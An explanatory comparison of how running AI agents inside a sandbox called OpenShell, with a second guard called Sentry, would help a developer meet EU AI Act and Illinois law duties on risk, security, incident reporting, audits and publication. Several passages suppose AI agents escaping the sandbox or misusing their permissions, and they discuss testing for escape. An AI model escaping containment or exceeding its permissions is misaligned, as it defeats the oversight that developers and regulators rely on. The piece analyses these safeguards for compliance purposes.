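Suppose a large AI developer sells its newest model in Europe and the United States and runs all its own agents inside OpenShell, with Sentry as a second guard. The table compares how far this setup would help the developer comply with the EU AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models and with the Illinois law after its audit requirement begins in 2028.

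| Duty | EU AI Act | Illinois law | What containment contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the risk | Mitigate systemic risks | Apply the measures in its framework | Blocks many routes out, if the limits are tight |
| Protect the model | Secure the model and its infrastructure | Follow its published practices for securing unreleased models | Keeps agents away from the model's weights |
| Assess the risk | Evaluate the model, including by simulated attack | Assess catastrophic risk, including from internal use | A safer place to run the tests |
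| Report incidents | Tell the AI Office without undue delay | Tell the state within 72 hours | Logs of what the agents tried to do |
| Outside audit | No yearly audit in the Act itself | Every year | Records for the auditor to examine |
| Publish information | Give documents to authorities and a summary of training data to the public | Publish the framework, model reports and audit findings | Almost nothing |

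The design helps most with the first two duties, but the developer can't rely on it completely even for those, because an agent can still misuse its permissions and an employee can still steal the model.

Risk assessment remains the developer's job. A sandbox makes it safer to test whether a model can write a dangerous virus or break into a bank, but the developer still has to design those tests and interpret the results. The developer also has to test whether models can escape the sandbox, preferably using the same models it is meant to contain.

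If an agent escapes, the logs should help the developer work out what happened in time to meet the reporting deadline. Someone still has to notice the escape, decide whether it meets the legal definition and send the report. The Illinois definition closely follows California's, so an escape that injures nobody may not meet it.

The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

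An ordinary bank that uses the same software for customer service has neither set of duties. In Ohio, though, OpenShell's access rules could form part of the bank's written security programme and so help it defend against a lawsuit over stolen data. The bank would still need the rest of the programme, including rules for its staff and locks on its server rooms.

The Illinois law could also make OpenShell compulsory for the developer, although it never mentions the software. If the developer states in its framework that all its agents run inside OpenShell, and then runs some outside it, it has broken the framework and faces a penalty. It can change the framework, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. A cautious lawyer would probably advise the developer to promise only "appropriate isolation", which would leave the auditor with much less to check.
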